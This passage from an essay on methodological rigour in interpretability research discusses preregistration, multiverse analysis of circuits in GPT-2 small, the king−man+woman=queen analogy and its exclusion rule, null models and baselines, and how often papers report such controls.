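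*Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. One plausible reason for the difference from registered reports is that journals accept registered reports before the results are known, but decide on preregistered studies afterwards. Neither comparison was a randomised experiment.

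Preregistration is meant to limit the choices researchers make after seeing their data, but it does much less about a default that everybody shares. A team in 2013 could have preregistered the analogy test, including its exclusion rule, and still got the same inflated score. A reviewer of a registered report might at least have questioned the rule before the team had a result to defend.

A multiverse analysis can expose a default, but only if somebody recognises it as a choice. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity as

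(highest score − lowest score) / average score

We can apply this to the analogy accuracies that Nissim and colleagues reported. If we keep the exclusion rule and vary only the formula, the scores are 0.74 and 0.75 and the sensitivity is 0.01, so the result looks very stable. If we add the two scores without the rule, 0.21 and 0.47, the sensitivity is 1.0, which means the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about as large as the average of all four.

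Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined a multiverse analysis with preregistration to study circuits in GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven aspects of the analysis, including the search method, type of ablation, score and size threshold, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where the circuit was in the model and how large it was.

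Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about location. The statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers in 47.9% of cases, in late layers in 43.6% and in middle layers in 8.5%, so the chance that two of them disagree about location is

1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) = 0.57

The score was the most influential choice, but agreeing on it lowered the 73% only to 59%. When Mahale compared only locations, and only between circuits of the same size, the figure was 27%. That is probably a fairer estimate of how often two careful teams would disagree, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000 and few researchers would defend both extremes. It is still a lot of disagreement for a small, heavily studied model, although the study covers only that model and one task.

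A mild form of preregistration also appears in AI safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI models, requires developers to state what evidence could have changed their conclusion. For full credit they must also state whether they preregistered that interpretation, although on a literal reading a developer could meet this second requirement by answering "no".

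### A full entry for king and queen

The king and queen claim can serve as an example of an entry that follows the rules. The Dutch eScience Center (2019) published the most basic correction, that the calculation lands nearest to king. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) supplies a useful control by applying the step from man to woman to 550 pairs of words unrelated to gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gave "apples", and the step found the right plural 76% of the time. A gender step shouldn't turn nouns into plurals, so these answers must come mostly from how close a noun and its plural already are.

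| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as usually stated | king − man + woman = queen |
| Procedure | Add the step from man to woman to king, and return the word with the highest cosine to the result |
| Restriction | The answer may not be king, man or woman |
| Result for this question | Queen with the restriction, king without it |
| Accuracy on the full test, Google News embeddings | 0.74 with the restriction, 0.21 without it |
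| Same test, product formula | 0.75 with the restriction, 0.47 without it |
| Baselines, web and Wikipedia embeddings | Full method 0.60; nearest word to the third word of the question 0.24; nearest word to the second and third combined 0.31 |
| Wrong step as a control | The step from man to woman finds 76% of plurals |
| Shuffled pairs, relations such as capitals and gender | True pairs are more parallel than shuffled ones 56% of the time, against 50% by chance |
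| How the example was chosen | By hand, as an illustration; the full test has 506 gender questions |
| Permitted conclusion | Of the words not in the question, queen is nearest to king − man + woman. Across many relations, adding the step improves accuracy. The example does not establish a gender direction that all such pairs share. |

The accuracies in the table come from Nissim and colleagues, the baselines from Linzen, and the shuffled pairs from Fournier and colleagues. These teams used different embeddings, so subtracting the 0.24 from the 0.74 would not be a valid comparison. A team writing an entry for a new embedding would calculate every row on that embedding. It would also report gender results separately, since most of the scores above are averages over many relations.

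The number of questions also needs explaining. The 506 gender questions appear to come from only 23 word pairs, each combined with the other 22 (23 × 22 = 506), so they are far from 506 independent tests.

Few abstracts have room for the table, but the first sentence of the permitted conclusion will fit. It includes the restriction and is only a few words longer than the famous version.

### How common such controls are

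Published surveys don't count how many interpretability papers include a null model or randomly drawn examples, but they do measure related habits. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% included a user study.

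The team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The questions were also about what papers claimed to have done, so the share of papers that ran a good test may be below 56%. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 13 had relied on sanity checks, and 8 had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which its creators used language models to extract from ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers. Most of the 2025 findings rest on a single dataset and a single model. Most are also correlational, meaning that the researchers measured something without changing anything inside the model. The catalogue draws on roughly the 15% of papers that an automatic filter ranked as most relevant, so these proportions may not hold for the other papers.

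Lin and Liu's figures are worse. They report that none of ten mechanistic interpretability papers had a test that could have falsified its claim, and that none of 30 had a section on its causal assumptions. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, as they acknowledge, and they count Bricken and colleagues' paper among those without a test, although that team had compared its features with those of a random transformer. The people who coded the 30 papers had only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper contains such a section.

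Other assessments rely on judgement rather than counts. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's current problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none clearly passes all three. Nearby fields have similar gaps. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only four mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs.

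#### What conferences and benchmarks ask for

NeurIPS has authors complete a 16-question checklist, which Korznikov and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 paper. Authors state whether the abstract's claims match the results, and whether the main experiments come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) contains the same guidance on error bars. Authors also state whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments, which might give readers a faint idea of how much searching the researchers did. None of the questions covers null models, simple baselines or how the authors chose their examples.

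Error bars would not have exposed the inflated score on the analogy test. The test has 19,544 questions, so the usual 95% interval around an accuracy of 0.74 is only about 0.006 on either side.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide differences between experiments. Korznikov and colleagues answered yes to the question about error bars and cited spreads across runs for all their measures, but according to a figure caption in the same paper, the interpretability score comes from a single run.

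Benchmarks set some evaluation choices for everyone, so a team that uses them can't design its own score to favor its method. Barez and colleagues point to SAEBench and to shared tests for circuits, steering and locating concepts. But a poor default in a benchmark affects every study that uses it, and Chanin found unreliable defaults in two of SAEBench's tests. A team testing a new SAE also has to run a random version through the same tests to get a null-model score.

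### Objections and replies

The rules differ greatly in how much computing they require. Dropping the exclusion rule takes one more run of the search, and drawing 20 neurons at random takes almost no computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several null models require at most one pass through the network, and that 20 random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

SAEs take more computing time, because someone has to train each random version. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor per SAE. At that rate, training a new design and its three baselines with three seeds each would take 144 hours, instead of 12 for training the new design once. A laboratory can manage that, but it could be a burden for a student or for anyone working with a much larger model.

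*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random sets of attention heads as a control, then repeated this with eight more seeds. The seed hardly mattered in one model but explained most of the effect in another. The paper recommends a reasonable compromise, stopping at one random control if its effect is small and in the expected direction, and running at least five if the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

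Strict rules might also discourage people from exploring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work for this reason. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field should start free-form, though they think interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards. The exemption is sensible but easy to abuse, because an illustration can become standard evidence once others cite it, as the car-and-dog circuit did. Authors can't control how others cite their work, but they can put the word "chosen" in the same sentence as the claim, which takes little effort and leaves them free to explore.

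No null model is correct for every purpose, and the wrong one can reverse a result. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, statements from discovered circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs and those from random circuits in 68%, which made circuit discovery look less consistent than chance. But a large random circuit touches every component of the model, so all large random circuits produce the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs and those from random circuits in 42%.

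Mahale had preregistered the misleading comparison, so preregistration did not prevent the mistake. Breaking the results down by size revealed it. Authors have to choose a null model, but they can state which one they used and which explanation it rules out. They can also check whether the answer holds within subgroups.

Teams can also follow the baseline rule and still pick a weak baseline. The circuit studies that Arora and colleagues corrected did compare SAE features with neurons, but they measured the neurons in the wrong place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its procedure makes the framing of a task visible but can't stop authors from choosing a framing that suits their favoured explanation. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

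Korznikov and colleagues' protocol is harder to evade because authors cannot choose the baselines, but the three it requires suit only one kind of method. Letting a sceptic choose the baseline would work for more kinds of method, and reviewers of a registered report can make that choice before anyone knows the results.

Critics also make evaluation choices, and these can hide a true finding. Without the exclusion rule, word2vec does very badly on inflection, although the comparison with shuffled pairs supports a shared direction. A critic who published only that score would have dismissed one of the better-supported regularities in word embeddings. Shi and colleagues raised a similar complaint about the correction for similarity scores. Critics should therefore report the alternatives too, as Nissim and colleagues did by printing the analogy scores with and without the rule.
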